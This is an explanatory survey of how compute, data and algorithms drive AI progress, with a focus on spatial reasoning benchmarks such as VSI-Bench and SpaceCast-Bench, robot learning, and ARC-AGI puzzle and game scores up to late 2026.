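# Computing power, data and algorithms as drivers of spatial and embodied AI

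## Computing power, data and algorithms as inputs to AI, and how fast each is growing

Developers improve artificial intelligence systems by using more computing power (compute), gathering more or better data, or finding better algorithms. Most skills need all three. For example, a robot that folds a shirt it has never seen learns from recordings, many of them made while a person steered its arms to fold other shirts, and from a much larger store of images and text from the internet. During training, computers adjust millions or billions of numbers inside a neural network until the movements it predicts resemble the recorded ones. The robot also needs compute while it folds, to pick each next movement from what its cameras show. Algorithms are the methods, which include the network's structure, the training procedure, and whether the network predicts one small movement at a time or a whole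 second of movement at once.

Compute, data and algorithms can each hold the robot back. If the recordings cover only T-shirts on a white table, the robot may fail to fold a striped shirt on a bed. A network too large for the robot's computer runs too slowly to react before a sleeve slips. An algorithm that lets small errors build up will fail halfway through the fold, no matter how many recordings it learned from. The limiting input is whichever of the three would improve performance most if there were more of it. Forecasts depend on which one it is, because the inputs grow at different speeds. A company with money can rent more chips next month, but recording ten thousand hours of shirt folding requires ten thousand hours of human work.

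### Spatial reasoning and embodied AI

Spatial reasoning means working out positions, distances, shapes, directions and movements, including ones that are out of view. Embodied AI senses and acts through a physical body, such as a robot or a car. A system can be good at one and bad at the other. A vision-language model, which learns from images and text and answers in text, may correctly judge from a photograph of a living room that the sofa won't fit through the door. Moving the sofa requires sending motor commands many times a second, correcting when a wheel catches on the rug, and sensing grip and weight, which photographs don't record. A four-legged robot can cross rubble but be unable to answer questions about it.

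Mistakes also have worse consequences when a system acts physically. Unlike a wrong answer to a test question about a room, a wrong movement changes the scene, perhaps into one that the training data never covered, and the next movement has to start from there.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that programmers could fairly easily bring computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, yet struggled to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This observation is known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec's explanation was that animals have had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, while humans have had only a short time to practise abstract thought, so the older skills feel effortless even though they require an enormous amount of computation. Another explanation is a lack of data, since people have written down a great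 deal of their reasoning but almost nothing about what their fingers do. Faster chips should close the gap by themselves if the missing ingredient is computation, but they will not if it is a record of movement.

### How models learn

Pre-training is a first, long round of training on broad data. A language model is pre-trained to predict text, and its loss measures the size of its errors, so a lower loss means it has learned better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes this loss as a measure of how well a model compresses the information in text. Fine-tuning is further training for a particular use on a smaller set of data, such as one robot's recordings of laundry.

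Imitation learning trains a model to copy recorded actions. It needs good recordings, and it teaches little about recovering from mistakes that the person in the recording never made. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. This requires a way to score attempts and a great many attempts, which are much easier to make in a chess program or a simulator than with a real robot arm and glassware.

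### Measuring the inputs

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* presents a database from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, and gives the rules for counting FLOP. The total includes both pre-training and fine-tuning, and a combined multiply-and-add counts as two operations. The total is not adjusted for numerical precision, although chips perform low-precision arithmetic faster.

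When a developer does not publish the total compute used to train a model, outsiders estimate it from the hardware or from the model itself. For example, 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The second method multiplies the model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data, and then by six, roughly the number of operations per parameter per token. Inference compute, the arithmetic a trained model performs each time it answers or acts, is counted separately, and a robot has to complete it between one movement and the next.

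Data have no common unit. Language researchers count tokens, video researchers count hours or frames, and roboticists count hours or demonstrations. Even hours are not equivalent, because an hour of teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely, includes the robot's joint angles and commands, while an hour of film from a kitchen camera does not. Data quality also matters a great deal and is harder to measure than quantity.

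Algorithms have no unit, so researchers measure them by the compute they save. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho defines better software as whatever lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. Multiplying the actual compute by this efficiency gain gives the "effective compute". Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how a company would probably calculate the gain. Suppose the company trained its best 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. From how the 2025 methods improved with compute, it works out that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model. The gain in algorithmic efficiency is then 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or a little over threefold.

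### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula relating a model's error to its size, its data or its training compute. A common form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is a floor that no amount of scaling removes, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable. The other two terms are the error due to a network of finite size and the error due to a finite amount of data. The constants A, B, α and β come from fitting the curve to many trained models.

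Because the exponents are small, large reductions in error are expensive. If β is 0.1, doubling the data multiplies the data term by 2^−0.1, or about 0.93, which removes about 7% of that part of the error. Ten times the data removes 21%, and halving the term takes 2^10, or about a thousand, times as much data. If β were 0.3, ten times the data would halve it. Developers therefore need a measured exponent to estimate how much a given increase in data will reduce the error.

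Kaplan, then at OpenAI, and colleagues published the best-known early scaling law for language models in 2020, and concluded that most of any extra compute should go into larger networks. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found instead that network size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, beat a model four times its size that had used about the same compute on far less text. Companies now follow neither recipe. Running a model costs money each time someone uses it, so they train smaller networks for much longer than the 2022 formula recommends. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, put the excess at up to a hundredfold for frontier models, the most capable of their day. The general shape of the curve has held up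 better than the advice on how to spend compute, and researchers have since looked for the same shape in robot learning.

### Growth in compute

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. Our World in Data gives 4.3-fold a year for a wider set of notable models going back to 2010. The highest training compute estimate for a single model so far is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from September 2026.

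There are signs that growth in the training compute of the largest models has slowed. Epoch AI's previous record holder, Grok 4, was released in July 2025 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The record therefore less than doubled in fourteen months, whereas the old trend would have multiplied it by more than six. The evidence is thin, because about half of notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest and best. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and outsiders had typically guessed too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic that this total includes reinforcement learning. Since Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models, the largest ones may have used more.

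Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts growth in the total capacity in existence at 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives a more recent figure of 2.6-fold over a single year. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over that year.

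The computing power used in training runs can grow faster than the chip supply only while the leading companies take a larger share of that supply. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their use grew fivefold a year while the total grew 2.6-fold, a 25% share would rise to nearly 100% in about two years. Growth in training runs will therefore almost certainly slow somewhat unless chip production speeds up again.

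### Growth in data

Figures for data are older and weaker. *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (Space War, 2026) reports that Stanford's 2025 AI Index found the training sets of language models doubling in size every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. The stock of data that developers draw on grows much more slowly. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032 if trends held. Patel and Han also argue that nobody is producing another internet and that curation can improve a fixed set of data only so far.

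Video is a larger source of data, and cameras add to it every day. It is more useful for spatial reasoning than for controlling robot hands, because a clip of somebody folding a shirt shows where the fingers went but not how hard they pulled.

### Growth in algorithmic efficiency

The most careful recent estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Most benchmarks (standard tests) become too easy within years or even months, so the paper combines 38 of them into a single measure of capability that covers many years. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 AI models and fits a statistical model in which each score depends on the gap between the AI's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, each expressed as one number. Because the benchmarks overlap in the AI models they cover, they can all be placed on the same scale.

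They then assumed that capability C depends on training compute F as C = k log F + b, where k measures how much capability rises with compute and b represents the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, because models within each family differ in size and training compute but use the same algorithms. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

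The sixfold estimate is very uncertain, and Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. The uncertainty comes from k, which they estimated from only twelve models. The first two Llama families imply gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, and the team could not find out why.

Other estimates vary just as widely, partly because they measure different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares an older estimate of about threefold a year, for pre-training between 2012 and 2023, with 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. The larger numbers track the least training compute needed to match a level that another model has already reached, and they include training after pre-training. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds data and model size fixed and finds only about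 1.6-fold a year. Ho's best guess in the essay for Epoch AI is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and he warns that his guess might change from day to day.

Evidence from inside a company points toward the faster estimates of algorithmic progress. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, but also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Without rapid algorithmic progress, it is hard to explain how models trained on under 10^26 FLOP could be at the frontier. However, such statements use "algorithmic" loosely, and much of the progress they describe may come from data.

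### Why the inputs are hard to separate

Most estimates of algorithmic progress subtract the effect of compute and attribute the remaining gains to algorithms. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that a large part of these remaining gains comes from better data, such as cleaner web text, better mixtures, and synthetic examples aimed at the tasks people care about. He argues from experience and offers little detailed evidence.

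Patel and Han later ran the experiment. They trained combinations of representative public model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better data had multiplied efficiency by 12.0 and better models by 3.7. The two gains were nearly independent, and simply adding them explained 88% of the variation in scores. Together they multiplied efficiency by about 44 over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, well short of Ho and colleagues' sixfold. The small budget is a weakness, as GPT-6 Astra used roughly a hundred million times more. Small networks have limited capacity and benefit from carefully selected text, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality than with many passes over the best. Patel and Han also point out that much of the work on models served to keep very large training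 runs from breaking down, a benefit that does not show up in small experiments.

Some algorithms bring large gains only with more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, starts from an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed known innovations one at a time from small models and added published results for others, but together these explained less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the rest appeared when they varied the scale. Compared with the LSTM, an older network design, the Transformer behind today's language models was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the gap exceeds 20,000 times. As Ho objects, that is a long extrapolation, five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment. If it holds, much of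 the apparent algorithmic progress came from applying more compute to a few old inventions. One of the two largest contributions was the 2022 advice to balance network size and data, an algorithmic discovery about how much data to use.

Developers can also use compute to generate data. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. The language model DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. This apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, so Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate. Similarly, simulators use compute to generate training data for robots.

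Finding better algorithms takes compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations in two leading language models and found that, among those that took significant resources to develop, the compute required had doubled every year. In a simple model from *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), the speed of software progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45, so doubling the compute for experiments with the same staff speeds progress up by 37%.

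### Finding the limiting input

Because computing power, data and algorithms are so closely linked, their growth rates alone cannot show which of them produced a particular skill. Robot models also train on far less compute than frontier language models. To identify the input limiting a skill, researchers therefore need to check which input changed just before the skill appeared and what happened in experiments that varied only one input.

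Evidence from the timing of a new skill is easier to get but weaker, because compute, data and methods tend to grow together, which usually leaves several possible causes. Timing is better for ruling causes out. If a robot starts folding unfamiliar shirts after its developers add recordings but keep the same network and computers, it didn't need more compute to gain that skill.

Varying one input at a time gives stronger evidence. For the shirt, a laboratory would train the same network on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 hours of folding and count the successes on new shirts, then hold the hours at 1,000 and vary the network. Such experiments are expensive, so researchers mostly run them small, and the results hold only near the amounts they tried. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published for language models show how quickly the limiting input can change. For a network of 3 billion parameters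 trained on 1 billion tokens, doubling the data lowers the loss by 0.22 and doubling the network lowers it by 0.05, so data is the limiting input. When the same network is trained on 100 billion tokens, doubling the data lowers the loss by 0.06, barely more than doubling the network does.

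## Answering questions about space from photographs and video

In spatial question answering, a vision-language model receives photographs or video frames and a question, such as how far the keyboard is from the television. The task is a useful first case because researchers have varied the training data while keeping the network fixed. It needs no robot, and anyone with 3D scans of rooms can generate millions of training questions.

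### How an image becomes tokens

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, so the system first has to convert the picture into tokens. A vision encoder, a neural network for images, cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers describing its content. A picture of 384 by 384 pixels, cut into 16-pixel squares, gives 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in all. A smaller network, the connector, converts these lists into image tokens in the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image tokens together with the question. For a video, the system usually takes in a few dozen still frames.

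In *Scaling and Beyond*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) identify where this process can lose spatial information, starting with the training data. Developers commonly train the encoder on captioned pictures from the internet, so that it gives a picture and its caption similar numbers. To match a photo with "a cat on a sofa", the encoder has to register a cat and a sofa. It gains little from registering that the sofa is three meters away or that the photographer was crouching, because captions seldom mention these details. Zhang and colleagues measured how often common spatial prepositions appear in four caption collections, leaving out uses like "under $25". The figure was 0.22% in LAION-2B, which has billions of captions from the web. It was 65% in ShareGPT4V-PT, whose captions are much more detailed, but that set has only 1.2 million of them and they are expensive to produce.

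The later steps can lose more spatial information. Some connectors save computation by averaging neighboring patches, which blurs their positions. The language model also takes its tokens in a line. In the 24-by-24 example, the patch to the right of a given patch comes next, while the patch directly below it comes 24 places later. Qwen2-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, addresses this by giving each token separate position numbers for time, height and width. Finally, most vision-language models get feedback during training only on the words they produce, so training does not correct a wrong internal layout of the room if the words are right.

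A model can also fail to use information that its image encoder has preserved. In October 2026, researchers showed models solid shapes built from 10 to 15 colored blocks and asked how many blocks there were of each color. People got 93% of the shapes right, while the best model got 7%. Qwen3.5-27B got only 3%, yet a small network trained on the image features entering its language model recovered the exact counts for 65% of the shapes.

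### Working through one question

The question about the keyboard and the television comes from VSI-Bench, a test that Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Thinking in Space*. Suppose the video starts at a desk, and the keyboard leaves the picture before the television appears. The model needs to know how far each object was from the camera, and apparent size is one clue. A camera with a 90-degree view captures a strip 2 meters wide at a distance of 1 meter, so a 45-centimeter keyboard that fills 22% of the picture's width is about 1 meter away. Say the same method puts the television 2.4 meters away.

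The model also needs an estimate of how the camera moved. If the person filming stood still and turned 90 degrees, the two lines of sight form a right angle, and the distance between the objects is √(1.0² + 2.4²) = 2.6 meters. If the model estimates the turn at 60 degrees, it gets 2.1 meters. This mistake is easy to make because 32 frames from a two-minute video are about four seconds apart, and most of the turn may fall between two frames. A model need not calculate any of this explicitly, but it needs something equivalent to be reliably right.

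VSI-Bench gives partial credit for numerical answers. The score is the share of ten limits on relative error, from 50% down to 5%, that the answer meets. If two objects are 2.6 meters apart, an answer of 2.1 meters is 19% off, so it meets seven limits and scores 70%. An answer of 2.5 meters scores 100%, but a model could give that answer without using the video, since many pairs of objects in a living room are about that far apart.

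### People and models on VSI-Bench

VSI-Bench has more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of homes, offices, laboratories and factories. Its eight question types include object counts, sizes, distances, directions, routes and order of appearance. The videos come from collections of 3D scans that record where every object is, so software could work out most of the correct answers.

On a sample of 400 questions, people averaged 79%. The best of 15 models in December 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 45.4% on the full test. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 34.0%, the same as a program that always gives the most common answer to each kind of question. Seven of the 12 open models scored below that. People scored 94 to 100% on questions about layout and order. Their lead over the models was much smaller on sizes and distances, which people also estimate imprecisely.

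Yang and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to explain 163 of its wrong answers. They attributed about 71% of the errors to spatial reasoning and the rest to failures such as not recognizing an object. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, so this breakdown is only suggestive.

Telling the model to reason step by step in writing lowered its average score by about 4%, with the largest drops in estimates of object and room size. The same instruction raised its score on a general video test from 77.2% to 79.8%. When the model first placed the objects on a 10-by-10 grid, its accuracy in judging which of them were closer together rose from 46% to 56%. Accuracy reached 66% when the model was given a correct map instead, and 78% when that map used a finer grid. The model's own maps were fairly good for objects near each other and poor for objects far apart. Much of the difficulty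 therefore lay in combining the frames into a single layout, although the model still got about a fifth of the answers wrong with the finer correct map.

### What more training data achieved

In November 2025, two groups tried to supply the missing data. *Cambrian-S* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VSI-590K, a training set of about 590,000 questions. The team included several of the people behind VSI-Bench. Most of the questions concern scanned or simulated rooms, where software can read off the distances and fill in a question template. For ordinary web videos, the team used other AI models to estimate the geometry one frame at a time.

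Fine-tuning a network on the VSI-590K dataset raised its VSI-Bench score from 28.5% to 63.2%. The final Cambrian-S model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 67.5%, compared with 51.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A version with 0.5 billion parameters scored 50.6%. Data was the limiting input on this test, since fine-tuning added 35 points without changing the network's size, compared with 17 points from making the network fourteen times larger.

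The source of the data mattered more than the amount. About 5,000 questions from one collection of scanned interiors raised the score by 13 points, while 20,000 questions from YouTube room tours raised it by 4. The three most useful sources were ScanNet, ScanNet++ and ARKitScenes, which also supplied the test videos. Yang and colleagues used different rooms for training, but the filming style and kinds of question were similar to those in the test. Cambrian-S scored 41.8% on route planning, the only VSI-Bench task with no training questions, compared with 45.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

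In *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the SenseNova-SI models on a much larger set of 8.5 million questions, including VSI-590K, without changing the design of the networks. Many of the new questions concern perspective-taking, or working out how a scene looks from another position. This training raised InternVL3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from 42.1% to 68.8% on VSI-Bench and from 45.7% to 61.5% on average across eight spatial tests. On the same eight tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 (the August 2025 version) averaged 58.8% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) averaged 63.8%. On VSI-Bench, these two scored 55.0% and 52.5%, so general-purpose models had gained far less there in a year than specialist models had.

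SenseNova-SI was trained on fourteen times as many questions as Cambrian-S and scored 1.3 points higher on VSI-Bench. The two started from different networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, but Cai and colleagues also saw the gains shrink as they added data in their own experiments. The extra data helped more on other tests. On MMSI-Bench, where experts wrote the questions by hand, SenseNova-SI scored 43.3% and Cambrian-S 27.1%, while people score 97.2%. New kinds of question seem to have helped more than additional questions of a familiar kind.

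A SenseNova-SI model with 2 billion parameters followed much the same curve as the 8-billion one on measurement and simple relations, but fell behind on perspective-taking. Neither needed much compute for fine-tuning. A run used 128 chips for about three days, or roughly 10^22 FLOP at 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip. GPT-6 Astra took about 70,000 times as much, although the fine-tuning figure excludes the original training of InternVL3.

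Cai and colleagues also used SenseNova-SI to control a simulated robot arm without further training. It succeeded on 16.6% of instructions with spatial terms such as "left" or "on top of", up from 10.4% for the original InternVL3-8B. GPT-4o succeeded on 37.5%, though its VSI-Bench score was half that of SenseNova-SI. A high score on spatial questions is evidently a poor guide to how well a model can direct a robot.

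### Long videos and shortcuts

The rooms in VSI-Bench appear in short, separate clips. Yang and colleagues therefore made two harder tests by joining room tours into videos of up to four hours. In the recall test, an out-of-place object such as a teddy bear appears at four points in the video, and the model has to put the four locations in order. In the counting test, the model has to count all the objects of one kind, such as chairs, across every room. Cambrian-S scored 38.3% on recall in ten-minute videos, 6.0% in one-hour videos and zero in longer ones. On counting, it scored 0.6% in ten-minute videos and zero in longer ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on one-hour videos, with 41.5% on recall and 10.9% on counting, but could not process a two-hour video as a single input.

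The Cambrian-S team concluded that more data would not be enough, so they trained the model to predict the encoder's output for the next frame. They treated a large prediction error as a sign that something new had appeared. For recall, the system compressed or dropped the predictable frames. For counting, it started a new count whenever the error jumped, as it does when the camera enters a new room, and added up the counts at the end. With these additions, the model's scores held up much better on long videos.

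Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing*, showed that both results had a simpler explanation. They solved the recall test using only an encoder that matches pictures to text. Their program kept the four frames most similar to the name of the object and compared them with the possible answers. It scored 98% on ten-minute videos and about 95% on four-hour ones. For the counting test, they played the same ten-minute video up to five more times in a row. Repeating the video does not change the number of chairs, but Cambrian-S's score fell from 42% to zero because its method relies on the camera never returning to a room. A high score on the recall test is therefore weak evidence of spatial reasoning, and the improvement in counting does not show that the model remembered where things were.

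Models can also answer some questions in short tests without using the images or video. On a version of VSI-Bench that leaves out questions answerable from text alone, Cambrian-S dropped from 67.5% to 59.9%, and SenseNova-SI from 68.7% to 62.8%. These drops are modest, so most of what the two models gained from their training data probably reflects use of the video. The problem is worse on MindCube, a test about imagining a scene from limited views. Cai and colleagues found that an earlier specialist model scored 51.7% with the images and 50.7% without them. SenseNova-SI fell from 85.6% to 52.5% when the images were removed. SenseNova-SI does use the images, but a model that has learned how the questions are worded can get about half of them right without any images, compared with a third by random guessing.

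### Is the right data enough?

Zhang and colleagues argued in April 2025 that making existing models larger would not by itself give them spatial reasoning. They call for encoders that represent position better, connectors that keep the layout intact, and training objectives that reward correct geometry as well as correct words. They also want better data, which narrows their disagreement with Cai and colleagues, who argue, in effect, that it is too early to redesign the networks while large amounts of spatial data remain unused. In Cai and colleagues' comparison, SenseNova-SI scored 68.8% on VSI-Bench, against 46.3% for Spatial-MLLM, a model with a special encoder for 3D structure. The two models also differ in size and training data, so this does not show that the 3D encoder is useless. Cai and colleagues themselves doubt that data alone will bring models to human level.

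Training models to write out their reasoning before answering has already given disappointing results. Cai and colleagues trained models on about 100,000 examples with written reasoning in three different styles. When they trained only on questions about direction, the versions that reasoned scored between 17.0% and 31.8%, while a version that answered immediately scored 40.6%. The reasoning sometimes ran to thousands of words and often contradicted itself. Adding reinforcement learning did not help either.

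Three tests bear on the dispute. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents SiT-Bench, which gives the model a description of the scene in words and coordinates, with no image. *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) uses cluttered photographs with 21 objects on average, more than half of them partly hidden. *SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows several views of a room and tests whether the model can tell what would be true after a change, such as whether a lamp would still be visible if someone moved it behind the bed.

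| Test | Published | Questions | People | Guessing | Best model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT-Bench | January 2026 | 3,892 | 74.4% | 27.3% | 59.5% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| SpatiaLab, multiple choice | February 2026 | 1,400 | 87.6% | 25.0% | 54.9% (InternVL3.5-72B) |
| SpatiaLab, open answers | February 2026 | 1,400 | 64.9% | n/a | 40.9% (GPT-5-mini) |
| SpaceCast-Bench | October 2026 | 3,862 | 87.2% | 25.9% | 58.0% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |

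People also lose 23 points on SpatiaLab when they must answer in their own words, so some of the models' errors there may come from ambiguous questions or strict marking. Of these benchmarks, SpaceCast-Bench tested the newest models. Gemini 3 Flash (56.7%) and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus (55.3%) followed Gemini 3.5 Flash, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored 38.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 37.7%. The 21 models did not include GPT-6 Astra, released the month before, so the best system available in October 2026 might well score higher than 58%.

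Models do better when they receive the geometry as text. On SiT-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash nearly matched people at navigation and planning (77.1% against 78.2%), though not at counting objects across several views (38.9% against 73.4%). Writing out their reasoning also tended to help models, raising DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 37.1% to 43.7%. When Li and colleagues added the objects' 3D positions as text to the images in SpaceCast-Bench, commercial models gained 31 points on average. This gain, like the VSI-Bench maps, suggests that strong models can reason about a layout once they have it but often fail to extract it from the pictures.

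That seems to favor new encoders. However, Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on questions like those in SpaceCast-Bench but set in other rooms. Its score rose from 34.0% to 65.7% even though they left its vision encoder unchanged. The old encoder must have already passed on much of the necessary information, as it did for the colored blocks, and the language model learned to use it.

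The better argument against relying on data is that the gains transfer poorly to other kinds of question. The same fine-tuning raised Qwen3-VL-4B's average on six other spatial tests only from 33.5% to 38.1%. Six specialist models, including Cambrian-S and a later SenseNova-SI, scored between 25.7% and 29.1% on SpaceCast-Bench, close to the 25.9% expected from guessing and well below the best general-purpose models. The colored blocks show the same problem on a smaller scale. After fine-tuning on 800 examples, Qwen3.5-27B counted the blocks of every color correctly for 69% of the shapes. Asked which colors were most common, it answered 35% of the questions correctly from the images, but 74% when given its own counts as text.

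## Solving grid puzzles and unfamiliar games

The ARC-AGI tests are a series of grid puzzles and games. Each puzzle consists of small grids of numbers that stand for colors. Models usually receive the layout as text rather than pictures, so the tests measure how well they reason about positions and shapes when they have almost nothing to perceive. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019, and ARC Prize, a foundation he co-founded, now runs the series.

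### A worked puzzle

A puzzle gives two to five pairs of grids, before and after a hidden transformation, and then a new grid to transform. In this invented example, 0 is black, 3 is green and 4 is yellow.

```
First pair
0 3 3 3 0 0 0        0 3 3 3 0 0 0
0 3 0 3 0 3 0   ->   0 3 4 3 0 3 0
0 3 3 3 0 0 0        0 3 3 3 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0 0 0

Second pair
3 3 3 0 3 3 3        3 3 3 0 3 3 3
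3 0 3 0 0 0 3   ->   3 4 3 0 0 0 3
3 3 3 0 3 3 3        3 3 3 0 3 3 3
0 0 0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0 0 0

New grid
0 3 3 3 3 0 0
0 3 0 0 3 0 0   ->   ?
0 3 0 3 3 0 0
0 3 3 3 0 0 0
```

After the first pair, the rule could be "color the third cell of the second row", "color the middle of a green square" or "color whatever green encloses". The second pair rules out the position rule, because the yellow cell is now in another column. It also shows that a green shape with a gap stays empty. The new grid has no green square, only an irregular loop, so only the enclosure rule works. The answer is to turn the three black cells inside the loop yellow.

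*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) lists the knowledge that the puzzles assume, such as counting, symmetry, connectivity and the idea that objects persist. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old answers doesn't help. The second version of the benchmark, from March 2025, keeps the first version's format but needs more steps of reasoning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the third version, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2.

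### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the earlier grid puzzles with simple video games. At each turn the player receives a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colors and a set of legal actions, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The player gets no explanation of which cells form an object, what the actions do or how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to learn by trial and error that the patrols are dangerous. Later levels add rules to the ones already learned.

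The score depends on how many actions the player needs, so a model that eventually wins by trying everything scores poorly. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. According to *VISTA* (2026), matching the baseline earns full credit for a level, using fewer actions earns up to 115%, using more earns partial credit, and an unfinished level earns nothing. Later levels count for more.

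### Scores from 2020 to 2026

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%. Models took less time to reach high scores on the next two tests. Most of the scores below come from ARC Prize, which tests models on unpublished puzzles and games.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
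|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | n/a | n/a |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | n/a | n/a |
| March 2026 | Best model at ARC-AGI-3's launch | n/a | 0.5% | n/a |
| Early July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% | n/a |
| Late July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | n/a |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 79% | 97.7% |
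| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard-setup scores for November come from two posts by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) for Claude and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) for GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's results page lists a single score for Fable 5.2, 97.7%, and does not name the setup. The setup was probably an adapted one, since the page also shows OpenAI's newest models at their adapted scores.

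### Reasoning and inference compute

GPT-4o and its predecessors mostly answered straight away. Reasoning models such as o3 are trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and learn to try an idea, notice that it fails and try another. Writing out their reasoning did little to help models answer questions about filmed rooms, but it helps much more with grid puzzles, where the input is exact and the model can check its guess against the example pairs.

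The timing suggests that this training mattered more than larger pre-training runs, which had raised the score by five points in four years. But it doesn't isolate the cause, because OpenAI had also trained the o3 preview on most of the public practice puzzles, and the model used far more inference compute than GPT-4o. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that one configuration scored 75.7% and another, with 172 times as much compute per puzzle, scored 87.5%, a gain of about 1.6 points per doubling of compute.

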